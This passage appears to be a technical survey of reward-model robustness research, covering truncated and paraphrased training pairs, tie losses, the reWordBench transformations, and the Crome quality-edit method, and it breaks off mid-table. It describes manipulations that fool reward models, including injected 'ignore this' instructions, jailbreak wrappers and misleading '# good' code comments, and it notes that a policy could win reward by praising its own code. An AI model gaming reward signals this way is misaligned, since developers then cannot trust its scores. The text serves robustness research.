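A response cut to its first sentence is an easy negative because it contains almost none of the solution, while one that stops just before its conclusion is harder to reject. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) tested a trained judge on 250 irrelevant responses and 250 that worked through a problem without giving a final answer. The judge wrongly accepted 1.9% of the irrelevant responses and 15.1% of the unfinished ones. The correct answer could appear several times in the working of an unfinished response, where a judge looking for a match would find it. Adding a rule-based check lowered the error rate on unfinished responses to 11.5%.

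Developers could therefore cut solutions at several points, including just before the final answer. Responses cut there need more careful labeling, because a reader may consider them complete if the working already makes the answer plain, while a strict examiner would not. When the question is simple, the first sentence can also contain the whole answer, so developers may want to compare even the shortest pieces with the reference.

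Truncation also doesn't teach a reward model to penalize false statements, which is clearest when truncated text makes up a large part of the data. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, trained reward models for policies of 70 to 410 million parameters entirely on corrupted text. They corrupted passages from children's stories, news and encyclopedia articles in three ways, in equal proportions: cutting the text at half its length, shuffling its sentences, and substituting a text from another example. These edits suit very small models, which often lose track of the topic or stop in the wrong place, and the resulting rewards improved some of the policies. None of these edits adds false statements, however, so they don't train a reward model to score a true story above a false one told equally well.

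Training on the truncated third of these pairs also produces a preference for length. The complete text is always about twice as long as the cut one, so quality and length fall together, as they do in the ordinary pairs of the two-weight example. Shuffling sentences doesn't change length, and substituted texts are equally likely to be longer or shorter, so neither corrects the bias. A developer could correct it by including pairs in which a short, complete response is preferred to a long one that stops before the answer.

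## Meaning-preserving rewrites labelled as ties

Most of the edited pairs described so far train a reward model to give a lower score to a response with a flaw, such as a wrong number or an off-topic answer. The two responses in a paraphrase pair have the same content, so the pair is labelled a tie. Training on these ties, called *invariance training*, teaches the reward model to give the same content the same score however it is worded. Without it, a policy may be able to raise its score by changing only the wording.

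### Two ways to close a gap

The tie loss from the Moon example depends only on the gap between the two scores. The alternative is a squared penalty. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, used it in a reward model that learns from human ratings of single responses instead of preference pairs. For each rated response, training minimises

(r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, y′))²

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, s is its human rating, and y′ is a paraphrase of y. The first term keeps the score for y close to s, and the second keeps the score for y′ close to the score for y. The constant α sets the weight of the second term.

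Suppose people rated a response 3, and the reward model gives it 3.2 but gives its paraphrase only 1.2. The gap is 2, for which the tie loss is 1.127. With α = 10, the value in the main experiments, the squared penalty is 10 × 2² = 40. How strongly each one pulls the scores together depends on its slope:

| Gap between the scores | Slope of the tie loss | Slope of the squared penalty, α = 10 |
|---|---|---|
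| 0.2 | 0.05 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 80 |

The slope of the tie loss never exceeds 0.5, so a single mislabelled pair can't dominate training. The slope of the squared penalty grows in proportion to the gap, so the penalty acts most strongly on the paraphrases that the reward model scores most differently, including any whose meaning has changed. For a small gap d, the tie loss is close to 0.693 + d²/8, which makes it equivalent to a squared penalty with α = 0.125. The two settings are not strictly comparable, though, because human ratings fix the scale of the scores in only one of them.

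The squared penalty can also pull the original's score away from its rating. If the original is rated 3, the penalty weight is 10, and the reward model can't score the paraphrase above 1.2, the loss is lowest when the original scores (3 + 10 × 1.2) / 11 ≈ 1.36, less than half its rating. Plain data augmentation avoids this by giving the paraphrase the same rating as the original and minimising (r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, y′) − s)². The best score for the original is then still 3. Wu and colleagues tested both methods.

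### How far leading reward models fell

They first measured how sensitive existing reward models are, by applying 28 transformations to the pairs in RewardBench:

- Nine *controlled* transformations use fixed templates. They add ten quotation marks at each end of a text, for example, or append a random web address.
- Ten *naturalistic* ones imitate noise in real input, through paraphrases, typos, or translation into Spanish and back.
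- Nine *domain-targeted* ones apply to code, mathematics or safety. They include renaming variables, swapping the format of the final answer and wrapping a harmful request in a jailbreak prompt.

The benchmark measures rankings instead of raw scores because many of these changes are not quite neutral. A response inside twenty quotation marks has the same meaning but a worse style, so a slightly lower score would be reasonable. But if both responses have the quotation marks, the better one should still rank higher.

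The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for ten openly available reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench in December 2024.

| Transformation | Average change | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation marks around the prompt and responses | 0 | +4 to −2 |
| Typos using neighbouring keys | −5 | +6 to −17 |
| Paraphrase by a language model | −12 | −8 to −16 |
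| Translation into Spanish and back, five times | −14 | −5 to −21 |
| Better response quoted above the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | −17 | −3 to −43 |
| Letters replaced by look-alikes from other alphabets | −30 | −20 to −39 |
| Other response's code appended where it never runs | −48 | −17 to −78 |
| Comment "# bad" on every line of both programs | −2 | +22 to −20 |
| Comment "# bad" on the correct program, "# good" on the wrong one | −59 | −35 to −86 |

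The last two rows show that adding the same comment to both programs does little damage on average. The large loss comes from comments that contradict the code, so the reward models rely heavily on what comments claim, even though anyone can write them. A policy that learned to praise its own code in comments would probably get higher rewards.

Robustness also varied unpredictably between models. One jailbreak prompt cut the safety accuracy of the published Self-Taught Evaluator from 90.6% to 8.2% but raised another model's from 81.8% to 90.2%. The best of the seven models that score single responses no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 transformations. Raw scores sometimes changed a lot even when the rankings did not, which Wu and colleagues think could destabilise reinforcement learning.

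### Training on paraphrases alone

Wu and colleagues trained only on paraphrases and checked whether the benefit extended to the other transformations, since nobody can list every way text might vary. They started from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model and used HelpSteer2, a set of rated responses from open-ended conversations. Llama-3-70B paraphrased each response. In each cell below, the first figure is for ordinary training and the second is for training with the squared penalty.

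| Part of RewardBench | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, transformed pairs | Points lost to paraphrasing | Points lost to other transformations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 5.0 → 1.4 | 15.9 → 8.3 |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 6.6 → 6.4 | 17.1 → 8.9 |
| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 11.8 → 3.9 | 9.1 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 4.9 → 5.5 | 21.9 → 16.6 |

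The benefit extended to transformations absent from training and even to reasoning, although the training data contained no mathematics or code as such. On difficult chat, the total loss of accuracy fell from 16.6 to 8.7 points.

That halving overstates the improvement. About four of the eight points come from lower accuracy on the original pairs, and the rest from higher accuracy on the transformed ones. On safety, the whole reduction comes from lower accuracy on the original pairs, since accuracy on the transformed pairs also fell. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the lack of safety examples in HelpSteer2.

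Paraphrased pairs in difficult chat are an exception and did not benefit, even though they most resemble the training data. Subtracting the losses from the original accuracies gives an accuracy of about 64% before and 60% after. The responses in these pairs often differ in a small but decisive detail, so a reward model trained to ignore wording may also miss some of those details. The paraphrase figure for reasoning is harder to interpret because the benchmark's description excludes mathematics and code from paraphrasing.

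Plain augmentation generally gave intermediate results. On difficult chat, its accuracy fell 12.9 points to 54.6% when the pairs were transformed, barely above the accuracy from ordinary training. Showing the model more text therefore explains only part of the effect.

Wu and colleagues give results for several values of α on one transformation, the prompt that quotes the better response and then says to ignore it:

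| α | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, transformed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.5% | 28.2% |
| 1 | 82.4% | 37.0% |
| 3 | 80.8% | 59.5% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 57.1% |
| 10 | 82.6% | 65.8% |
| 20 | 80.2% | 72.0% |

Without the penalty, the reward model did much worse than chance, perhaps because it gave the better response a lower score for matching text that the prompt said to ignore. Paraphrasing changes exact words, so the penalty may have made the model rely less on matching. Going from no penalty to α = 20 lowered accuracy by 5 points on the original pairs and raised it by 44 on the transformed ones. But this transformation is an extreme case, and the best α differed between transformations.

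Two other tests used the reward models to select a policy's responses. In the first, each reward model picked the best of 64 samples, and in the second, the policy was trained on responses picked this way. Judge models preferred the responses obtained with the penalised reward model to those obtained with the ordinary one in up to 59% of comparisons.

Length does not fully explain the advantage, but the evidence for this is weak. Among responses that differed in length by at most three tokens, the win rates in three settings were 58%, 57% and 52% with Llama-3-70B as the judge, and 50%, 54% and 47% with a Qwen model. With 100 to 250 comparisons per setting, each figure has a standard error of three to five points. Llama-3-70B also wrote the training paraphrases, so the Qwen results, which average about 50%, are more independent. Srivastava and colleagues later used the same transformations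 to test reward models trained on both quality edits and ties.

### When a rewrite is not a tie

A rewrite must meet a stricter standard to be labelled a tie than to be used in the benchmark. The benchmark changes both responses, and the better one should still rank higher even if the change harms both. A tie pair compares a changed response with its unchanged original, so any harm makes the label false. Quotation marks and typos are therefore suitable for the benchmark but not for tie pairs. The same is true of shortened variable names, because the program runs as before but becomes harder to maintain.

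A developer who wants a reward model to handle typos can add them to both responses in an ordinary preference pair and keep the original label. In a model that scores responses by adding up features, the typos' effects on the two scores cancel, so the pair does not teach the model to ignore typos. The pair still trains a real neural network to judge quality in text that contains them.

Paraphrases can also drop a qualification. Wu and colleagues told their paraphraser to keep the meaning completely the same. In one of their examples, the paraphrase of "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins" describes the ocean as "home to a variety of creatures" that include these three, but no longer says they are common. This omission is harmless, but changing "most adults can take this safely" to "adults can take this safely" would make an answer about a medicine worse and possibly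 dangerous.

Rewriting without a language model can do more damage. Converting text to speech and back turned "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark". This rewrite is among the researchers' published examples, although they inspected the transformed texts by hand and used a program to discard such rewrites if they scored below 0.7 for similarity to the original. They used it only for testing, but if it were labelled as a tie in training data, it would teach a reward model that a garbled answer is as good as a clear one.

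A rewrite that keeps every fact may still be less clear. "Turn off the power, then remove the cover" and "Removal of the cover should follow disconnection of the power" describe the same steps, but the first is easier to follow. When a user asks for a slogan, a poem or a certain tone, the wording is a large part of the request, so it seems safest to leave such prompts out of paraphrase training.

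A strong paraphraser can instead improve a clumsy response, so the original and the paraphrase may no longer be equally good. Pairing two paraphrases of the same response, as with double rewriting, should reduce this problem.

### How ties can flatten scores

False ties can shift weight from quality to a shortcut. In the two-weight model, with a on quality and b on length, suppose the human rating equals quality. Quality and length, both in standard deviations, have a correlation of 0.5. Without paraphrases, the best weights are a = 1 and b = 0. Now suppose each paraphrase keeps the length but changes the quality by an amount δ. The squared penalty adds αa²δ² to the loss, and the best weights become

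a = 0.75 / (0.75 + αδ²) and b = 0.5 × (1 − a)

With α = 10 and a small error of δ = 0.1, a is 0.88 and b is 0.06, which does little harm. With δ = 0.5, a falls to 0.23 and b rises to 0.38. Length now has more weight than quality, because the paraphrases change quality but not length. The scores also vary less, with a standard deviation of 0.54 instead of 1.

Perfect paraphrases (δ = 0) would do no harm in this model. False ties may partly explain why the penalised reward model lost 1.7 to 5.7 points on original pairs. The loss may also have a more favourable explanation. Wu and colleagues suspect that shortcuts inflate accuracy on the original RewardBench. If they do, a reward model that stops using them would score lower there.

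*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) tested how many ties are too many, using the tie loss and 32,768 training pairs in every run. A larger reward model labelled the pairs, so the ties are different responses of similar quality, not paraphrases. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

| Share of ties | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Gemma 2, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 76.6% | 83.2% |
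| 25% | 76.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 75.5% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 44.2% | 49.3% |

Replacing three quarters of the ordinary pairs with ties changed accuracy by less than one point. With only ties, the reward model can minimize the loss by giving every response the same score, and accuracy collapsed. The gaps between scores may have begun to shrink before all the pairs were ties, without affecting the rankings. For the Llama model, the loss measured against the larger model's preferences rose from 0.33 with 25% ties to 0.53 with 75%, closer to the 0.693 that a constant score gives. But it was 1.04 with no ties, probably because training on wins alone had made the score gaps too large, so shrinking them somewhat was an improvement.

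Other results are mixed. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) trained reward models on scientists' ratings of research hypotheses and found that leaving out ties raised accuracy. In *RENEW* (2026), which learns models of simple game environments from preferences, including ties had small and inconsistent effects.

The clearest evidence against a fixed trade-off between consistency and accuracy comes from robotics. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) studies reward models that judge a robot's progress on a written instruction. Training penalised the variance of the scores across several verified paraphrases of the instruction, and both consistency and accuracy improved. For two paraphrases, this variance is a quarter of the squared gap between their scores. Robot instructions are short and the researchers had verified the paraphrases,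 so the training set probably contained few false ties. Results for chat may differ, because Wu and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that paraphrasing prompts worked less well than paraphrasing responses.

### Reward models with a tie zone

Another way to limit flattening is to give ties their own probability. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) notes that adapting RRM's tie pairs to Bradley-Terry training took a non-trivial modification. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied an extended formula from the statistics of comparisons. With d again the lead of A over B,

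P(A beats B) = sigmoid(d − log λ)
P(B beats A) = sigmoid(−d − log λ)

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary formula. At λ = 5, two equal scores give a 67% chance of a tie, and A needs a lead of 1.61 points for an even chance of winning.

The main difference is in how training treats clear wins. When the better response already leads by two points, the slope of the ordinary loss is 0.119, but with λ = 5 it is 0.404. Training therefore continues to widen the score gaps of clear wins for longer, which counteracts the tendency of ties to draw scores together. *Reward Lightning* (2026) trained a reward model for generated video with this formula and a threshold of 5. The score gaps of tied pairs clustered near zero, while those of clear wins stayed large.

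*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* objects that λ is one more setting to tune and that a reward model does not need to predict ties exactly. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids the tuning by learning the thresholds from data. Its labels have seven levels, from "significantly worse" through "about equal" to "significantly better". With only three levels and symmetric thresholds, its model would be the same as the formula above.

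On RewardBench, a Llama reward model trained this way ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The wrong response's average lead in misranked pairs fell from 3.83 to 0.50 points, which Afsharrad and colleagues present as a large reduction in the severity of errors. The drop in the number of errors is solid evidence of better judgement. The smaller leads are weaker evidence, because dividing every score by ten would also shrink them, and the training includes a term that keeps the thresholds small. Comparing the average lead in wrong rankings with that in correct ones would settle whether the errors became less severe. The experiment also doesn't separate the benefit of the "about equal" label from that of the other levels.

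The Ties domain in RewardBench 2 (Malik et al.) doesn't depend on the scale of a reward model's scores, because it compares the spread of scores among correct answers with the gap between correct and incorrect ones. If three correct answers score 5.0, 4.8 and 4.6 and a wrong one scores 3.0, the reward model passes, and it would still pass if every score were ten times smaller. A reward model that gave all four answers the same score would fail.

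Paraphrase training needs a similar test for long responses, which developers can build from edited text. In the Moon example, a developer could change "27 days" in the paraphrase to "14 days". The original and the paraphrase should score about the same, and the altered paraphrase should score clearly lower than both. *Judge Reliability Harness* automates this kind of check for judge models, testing whether scores change when the meaning changes and stay stable otherwise. It tested four judges on four benchmarks and found none uniformly reliable.

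## Edits along quality criteria when the shortcuts are unknown

A developer who pads responses or adds flattery must first suspect that the reward model uses length or flattery as a shortcut. Crome ("causally robust reward modeling"), a method from Srivastava and colleagues, instead edits only the qualities that make an answer good, such as accuracy, and never targets surface features. It is meant to produce a reward model that relies less on every shortcut, including those nobody has listed.

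### One question, ten edits

For each question in the training data, a language model reads the preferred and rejected answers and names five criteria, with weights that add up to one. For each criterion, the model lists five things that would make an answer better or worse. Using these lists, the editor model makes the preferred answer worse and the rejected answer better, one criterion at a time. Each edited copy forms a pair with its original.

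In a published example, the user asks for a table of two potential causes of global warming. The rejected answer is a less detailed version of the preferred one.

| Criterion and weight | Preferred answer made worse | Rejected answer made better |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 0.30 | Claims that greenhouse gases make the sky brighter | Explains that the gases trap heat and that dark surfaces absorb more sunlight |
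| Completeness, 0.25 | Leaves the description column empty | Adds that the gases trap heat and that warming has other causes |
| Clarity, 0.20 | Drops the explanation of trapped heat and an example about forests | Adds that the gases trap heat, and an example about deforestation |
| Format, 0.15 | Turns the table into running text | Adds an introductory sentence |
| Conciseness, 0.10 | Adds filler and repetition | Shortens the text and drops the column headings |

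A language model then checks whether each edit changed only its target criterion. It passed nine of the ten edits and rejected the attempt to make the weaker answer more concise. The labels on the resulting pairs are right, but the pairs do not separate completeness from clarity. The edits for these two criteria add the same sentence about trapped heat to the rejected answer, and the clarity edit to the preferred answer also makes it less complete.

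The preferred answer states that cleared land reflects less sunlight than forest, but cleared land usually reflects more. Neither the criteria nor the edits address this error.

The tie pairs need no further editing. Srivastava and colleagues take two answers to one question, original or edited, and attach them to an unrelated question. Two summaries of the themes of a Renaissance comedy, for example, become equally useless answers to a question about two standards for data cables. The full loss is

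sum over original and quality-edited pairs of −log sigmoid(r(better) − r(worse)) + λ × sum over tie pairs of the tie loss

with λ = 1 in the experiments. The published formula has a minus sign before λ, evidently a misprint, since it would reward the model for scoring tied answers differently.

The researchers started with about 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback and used Gemini 2.0 Flash as the editor. They generated roughly ten quality pairs and ten tie pairs for each original pair. After checking the pairs and filtering them by difficulty, they had a training set about 3.5 times the size of the original.

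### Why this can weaken a shortcut nobody named

In the two-weight model, quality edits can change the weight on a feature they never touch. If an edited copy is one unit worse but equally long, the score gap is a, the weight on quality. Ordinary pairs still require a + b = 2, so if the edited pairs are best fit at a = 2, then b, the weight on length, must be zero. The same holds if b is instead the weight on bold type or on some habit that no one has noticed.

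But if the damage is very obvious, *a* can rise above 2. This makes *b* negative, so the reward model penalises the feature. Crome's tie pairs may not prevent this, because a reward model can satisfy them just by checking relevance first.

The edited pairs also contain little information about how much each criterion matters. The loss does not use the weights in the table, so a pair that differs in format counts as much as one that differs in accuracy. Only the ordinary pairs, in which one answer may be more accurate and the other clearer, show how people weigh the criteria against each other.

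### Results on RewardBench

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with plain training and with RRM, which shuffles responses between prompts. The table gives accuracy for reward models built on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, averaged over three training runs. "Pairwise" models take both responses as input at once, and "scoring" models give each response a Bradley-Terry score.

| Part of RewardBench | Plain, pairwise | RRM, pairwise | Crome, pairwise | Plain, scoring | RRM, scoring | Crome, scoring |
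|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.90% | 97.12% | 97.54% | 97.26% | 97.21% | 96.28% |
| Difficult chat | 63.64% | 71.05% | 72.30% | 58.85% | 69.15% | 65.83% |
| Safety | 77.48% | 74.70% | 87.14% | 69.30% | 73.13% | 84.05% |
| Reasoning | 85.88% | 87.27% | 94.39% | 91.17% | 94.35% | 95.70% |
| Average | 81.22% | 82.54% | 87.84% | 79.14% | 83.46% | 85.46% |

Safety and reasoning account for more than 90% of Crome's 5.3-point advantage over RRM in the pairwise setting. In all six comparisons, which cover three base models and both designs, Crome's average was 1.1 to 5.5 points higher than RRM's, and its safety accuracy was at least 6.5 points higher. Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat in three of the six.

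RRM still trailed Crome when trained on 50% more examples, averaging 82.55%. Crome's lead narrowed to about 1.8 points with 20,000 questions from Skywork, a stronger preference dataset.

Some of the improvement could come from the editor model's own knowledge. When the researchers had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge the RewardBench pairs directly, it averaged 84.96%, compared with 87.90% for Crome, the reward model trained on its edits. They conclude that Crome learned more than its editor's judgments. That seems right for the average, but on safety Gemini scored 86.28% and Crome 86.96%, so much of Crome's gain there, its largest, may come from Gemini's knowledge.

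*RewardBench 2* gives a more mixed picture:

| Domain | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 58.74% | 55.79% | 65.26% |
| Precise instruction following | 33.75% | 37.50% | 31.87% |
| Mathematics | 63.93% | 66.12% | 61.75% |
| Safety | 54.89% | 57.33% | 66.67% |
| Staying on topic | 58.59% | 75.15% | 73.94% |
| Ties | 77.94% | 79.90% | 81.86% |
| Overall | 57.97% | 61.97% | 63.56% |

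Crome did worse than both plain training and RRM in instruction following and mathematics. The percentages are consistent with test sets of 160 and 183 questions, which would mean Crome trailed RRM by only nine questions in instruction following and eight in mathematics. Chance could explain much of that. Another plausible explanation is that an editor can make an explanation more accurate by adding a known fact, but has to solve the problem to correct a calculation, and another language model checks its work instead of a calculator.

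### Rewording and length

The original reWordBench data were unavailable, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt 23 of its transformations. The pairwise Crome model was more accurate than RRM on 21 of them and led by 9.1 points on average. The four largest leads, 25 to 51 points, came from three jailbreak prompts and from swapping the format of mathematical answers. These raise the average, so the median lead of 5.6 points is a better guide to the typical benefit.

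On one test, however, Crome was 31.1 points less accurate than RRM. In that test, the winning and losing programs each had the other's code appended where it never runs. Shortening the variable names in a program lowered Crome's accuracy by only 0.6 points.

The method does not always cause this loss. With scores instead of pairwise judgements, the same base model gained 0.6 points on appended code, and a pairwise model built on Qwen gained 19.8. The large gains also vary between models. On one jailbreak prompt, the pairwise Gemma model led RRM by 50.1 points, while the Qwen model trailed it by 4.5. The average over many transformations is therefore more reliable than any single result, and for the pairwise Qwen model the average gain was only 3.0 points.

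To test for a length shortcut, the researchers selected RewardBench pairs in which the correct response is shorter. On the 761 pairs where the difference was at least 100 tokens, plain training reached 63.54%, RRM 67.74% and Crome 83.24%. This result may partly repeat the gain on safety, because many of these pairs probably set a short refusal against a long harmful answer. A reward model that simply favoured short answers would also do well, as on the Chatbot Arena pairs. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that Crome avoids a length shortcut that no edit had targeted.

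### What happened to the policies

In one experiment, Gemma 2 went through three rounds of DPO. In each round, the policy generated four responses per prompt and was trained on the ones the reward model ranked highest and lowest. The table shows the AlpacaEval results.

| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Uncorrected win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
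| ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

Crome beats RRM by 3.7 points with the length correction but trails by 1.1 points without it. Its responses were 9% shorter than RRM's but nearly as long as those from plain training, so the policy shows no sign of a strong length penalty.

Crome had a clearer advantage in best-of-N selection. GPT-4 compared the responses that Crome and RRM chose for 2,985 prompts. With four candidates per prompt, Crome won 28% of comparisons, lost 14% and tied the rest. With 32 candidates, it won 45% and lost 22%. Its share of the decided comparisons barely changed, from 66% to 67%, so the increase in wins doesn't show that Crome holds up better under more optimization. Its wins increased because the two reward models chose the same or equally good responses less often. GPT-4 was instructed to put content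 before style and length, which is close to the standard that Crome trains for.

A safety test measured how often the selected response complied with a harmful request:

| Candidates per prompt | Plain | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.76% | 32.47% | 32.18% |
| 8 | 38.49% | 38.24% | 36.42% |
| 32 | 42.11% | 41.70% | 39.39% |

Crome selected fewer harmful responses than the other two models at every N, while refusals of harmless requests stayed at about the same rate. But all three did worse when there were more candidates to choose from, and Crome still tended to favor compliance despite its training on quality edits.

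### Which tie pairs help

The researchers also trained versions with other kinds of tie. In a *content-aligned* tie, the editor rewrites the rejected answer to match the preferred answer's content but keeps the rejected answer's style. The table shows each version's lead over RRM in percentage points.

| Ties added to the quality edits | RewardBench | Difficult chat only | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
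| None | +3.5 | −7.0 | +9.2 |
| Unrelated question | +5.4 | +0.7 | +8.1 |
| Paraphrase | +3.3 | −7.6 | +9.9 |
| Content-aligned | +3.4 | −5.3 | +12.5 |
| Unrelated question and content-aligned | +4.6 | −1.1 | +11.3 |

The figures in Srivastava and colleagues' paper do not support their claim that every kind of tie improved on quality edits alone. On RewardBench, adding paraphrase or content-aligned ties did slightly worse than quality edits alone, and on reWordBench, so did adding ties on unrelated questions.

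The pattern fits what each kind of tie trains the reward model to do. Ties on unrelated questions train it to use the prompt, which helps with difficult chat, but they do not require it to ignore style when both answers are relevant. Content-aligned ties do require this, and they gave the best result on reworded text. The mixture came second on both benchmarks, so a developer who cares about both has good reason to prefer it to the version the paper recommends.

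### A weaker editor

When Crome used the open-weight Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) to identify the criteria and make the edits, its accuracy was 85.15% on RewardBench and 67.90% on reWordBench. With Gemini it had reached 87.84% and 73.07%, while RRM had reached 82.53% and 64.68%. Crome with Gemma therefore kept about half of the advantage over RRM on RewardBench and two fifths on reWordBench, but on difficult chat it scored below RRM (68.75% against 72.04%). The approach does not depend on one particular editor, but its benefit depends a good deal on how capable the editor is.

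### Surface features in place of criteria

In another ablation, Srivastava and colleagues replaced the criteria with five surface features: emojis, length, formatting, fluency, and active or passive voice. Accuracy on RewardBench fell. They mark differences averaging 4.6 points on their chart but don't say what these compare. They are probably the gaps between the original version and the one with surface edits, since Crome's full gain over plain training was about seven points. If so, the version with surface edits still beat plain training by two to three points, perhaps because of its tie pairs.

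The labels explain why this result differs from those of studies in which surface edits helped. The ablation apparently kept Crome's recipe, which labels the response with more of the chosen feature as "better". When that feature is emojis or length, the recipe teaches the shortcuts that developers want to remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues instead added jargon or vagueness to answers that people had already rejected, so the added feature appeared only on the losing side of each pair. Paraphrase training labels a response and its reworded version as a tie.

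*DynaCF* avoids labelling surface edits at all. During training, it compares the preferred response's lead over the rejected one before and after a rule-based edit removes surface features from the preferred response. The average change in the lead, plus a penalty if the preference flips, gives a sensitivity s, and the original pair then counts in the loss with weight

max(0.1, 1 − s)

If the lead shrinks from 1.2 points to 0.5 without a flip, s is 0.7 and the pair gets a weight of 0.3. On the hard part of the benchmark RM-Bench, where surface features are a poor guide to quality, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter reward model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. When the researchers calculated the weights only once, before training, the smaller model reached 38.5%, lower than with ordinary training. At that point, the model has not yet learned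 the shortcuts that the edits are supposed to reveal.

Surface edits can therefore be useful if the developer knows which features are superficial. Crome does not require that knowledge, but it does require a correct list of what makes an answer good.

### The theorem and its assumptions

A 2025 preprint by Srivastava and colleagues includes a theorem about learning from quality edits. The version published at the ICLR conference in 2026 keeps only a remark about it. The theorem describes an idealised case:

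- Each criterion and each surface feature is either present or absent.
- The true reward adds up terms that depend on single criteria or pairs of criteria, and most possible terms are zero.
- Each edit flips one criterion and leaves the other criteria and every surface feature unchanged.
- The learner sees the exact change in true reward, not just a label. Among all the coefficients that fit, it chooses those with the smallest total absolute size.

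For k criteria, ℓ surface features and m edited pairs, the error in the learned coefficients is at most

c × T × (4/k + √(8 log(k + ℓ) / m))

where c is a constant and T is the total size of the true coefficients, leaving out a few of the largest. Surface features enter only through a logarithm. Going from a thousand of them to a million would roughly double the number of pairs needed to keep the second term the same, which is the formal version of the claim that nobody has to list them.

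The theorem offers less support than it seems to. A surface feature that never changes in an edited pair cancels out of the score gap, so the pairs contain no direct evidence about its weight. The theorem gives that feature zero weight because its learning rule favors small coefficients. Crome's training has no such rule, and it includes ordinary pairs in which length does predict the label. The theorem also leaves out the tie pairs, which Crome includes because real edits change some surface features along with quality.

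The bound is also too loose to be useful for the method as they used it. In the proof, the number of large coefficients left out of T has to be below k/80, and c is 4√2. With five criteria, that number must be zero, so T includes every coefficient and the bound is at least 4.5 × T. A learner that guessed zero for every coefficient would have an error of at most T, which is already within the bound, so the evidence for Crome is experimental.

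### Can a language model name the right criteria?

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether two editors, Gemini and Gemma, name the same criteria. Each named five criteria for each of 50 questions, and two other language models counted an average of 3.5 and 3.7 matches per question. But most of the matching criteria are broad, such as "clarity" and "correctness", and two models can agree on these and still overlook what a particular question requires.

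Research on *rubrics*, lists of criteria for judging answers, suggests that models often miss important criteria. *RubricBench* (2026) compared model-written rubrics with human ones and found that the models missed nearly half of the critical requirements, even when their lists had more than 13 items. The best method recovered 53.8% of the requirements, probably because it started from high-level criteria that people had written. For one instruction that was impossible to carry out in full, the human rubric required the answer to admit this, while the model's rubric checked for details such as particular software libraries.

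The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,147 difficult pairs in which human-written criteria raised judging accuracy by an average of 27% over model-written ones. It also concludes that a poor rubric can be worse than none, and that each model writes consistent criteria but these differ considerably between models. The high overlap between Gemini and Gemma may therefore not extend to more specific criteria.

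These studies used rubrics to judge answers, and rubrics fail differently when they are used to make training pairs. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives examples of wrong answers that can pass when a judge's rubric omits a requirement. In Crome, there are no edited pairs for an omitted criterion. The ordinary pairs still contain it, but its weight can fall as the weights on the edited criteria rise, as a shortcut's would. A wrong criterion does more direct damage. For the impossible instruction, an editor following the model's rubric would add the library and label the result "better".

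Sometimes people don't agree on the criteria for a good answer. In one RewardBench pair, a user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence, and the answer marked correct is a refusal. Crome, RRM and the plain reward model all scored the answer that drafted the notice higher, which many users would also prefer. Srivastava and colleagues count this as a failure, but whether it is one depends on how much weight a developer gives to caution.

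Other methods for unknown shortcuts do not need a list of criteria. Yang and colleagues split the reward model's internal representation into causal and non-causal parts. They report better robustness than ODIN and another method aimed at known biases, even though their method does not require specifying which feature to suppress. He and colleagues search a trained reward model for shortcuts and then make edited pairs to counter them. They use DPO to train the model that proposes the shortcuts, treating explanations that correctly predict score changes as the preferred examples. The search can only find shortcuts that the reward model already has, whereas quality edits could in principle prevent new ones from forming. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* similarly distinguishes methods like RRM, which weaken the influence of spurious features, from methods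 like Crome, which strengthen the influence of genuine ones. A developer could combine quality edits with the search by training on the edits first, searching the resulting reward model for remaining shortcuts, and adding pairs only for those.

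## Traces of the editing process as new shortcuts

An editor model that makes a response worse usually changes it in other ways too, such as by adding a phrase the model often uses or dropping a bullet list. If the edited response is always the rejected one, these changes predict the label, and a reward model can rank the pairs correctly by detecting the edit instead of the flaw. Pairs meant to remove one shortcut then teach the reward model a new one. Many published training sets have this weakness, including that of Bharadwaj and colleagues, in which the response with the added feature is always the worse one.

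### A phrase that predicts the label

Suppose a training set has 1,000 pairs, and in 300 of them the loser is an edited response. The editor likes the phrase "it is worth noting", which appears in 40% of edited responses and 2% of all others. If the phrase occurs independently in the two responses of a pair, the pairs in which only one response contains it divide as follows:

| Pairs | Phrase only in the worse response | Phrase only in the better response |
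|---|---|---|
| 300 with an edited loser | 117.6 | 3.6 |
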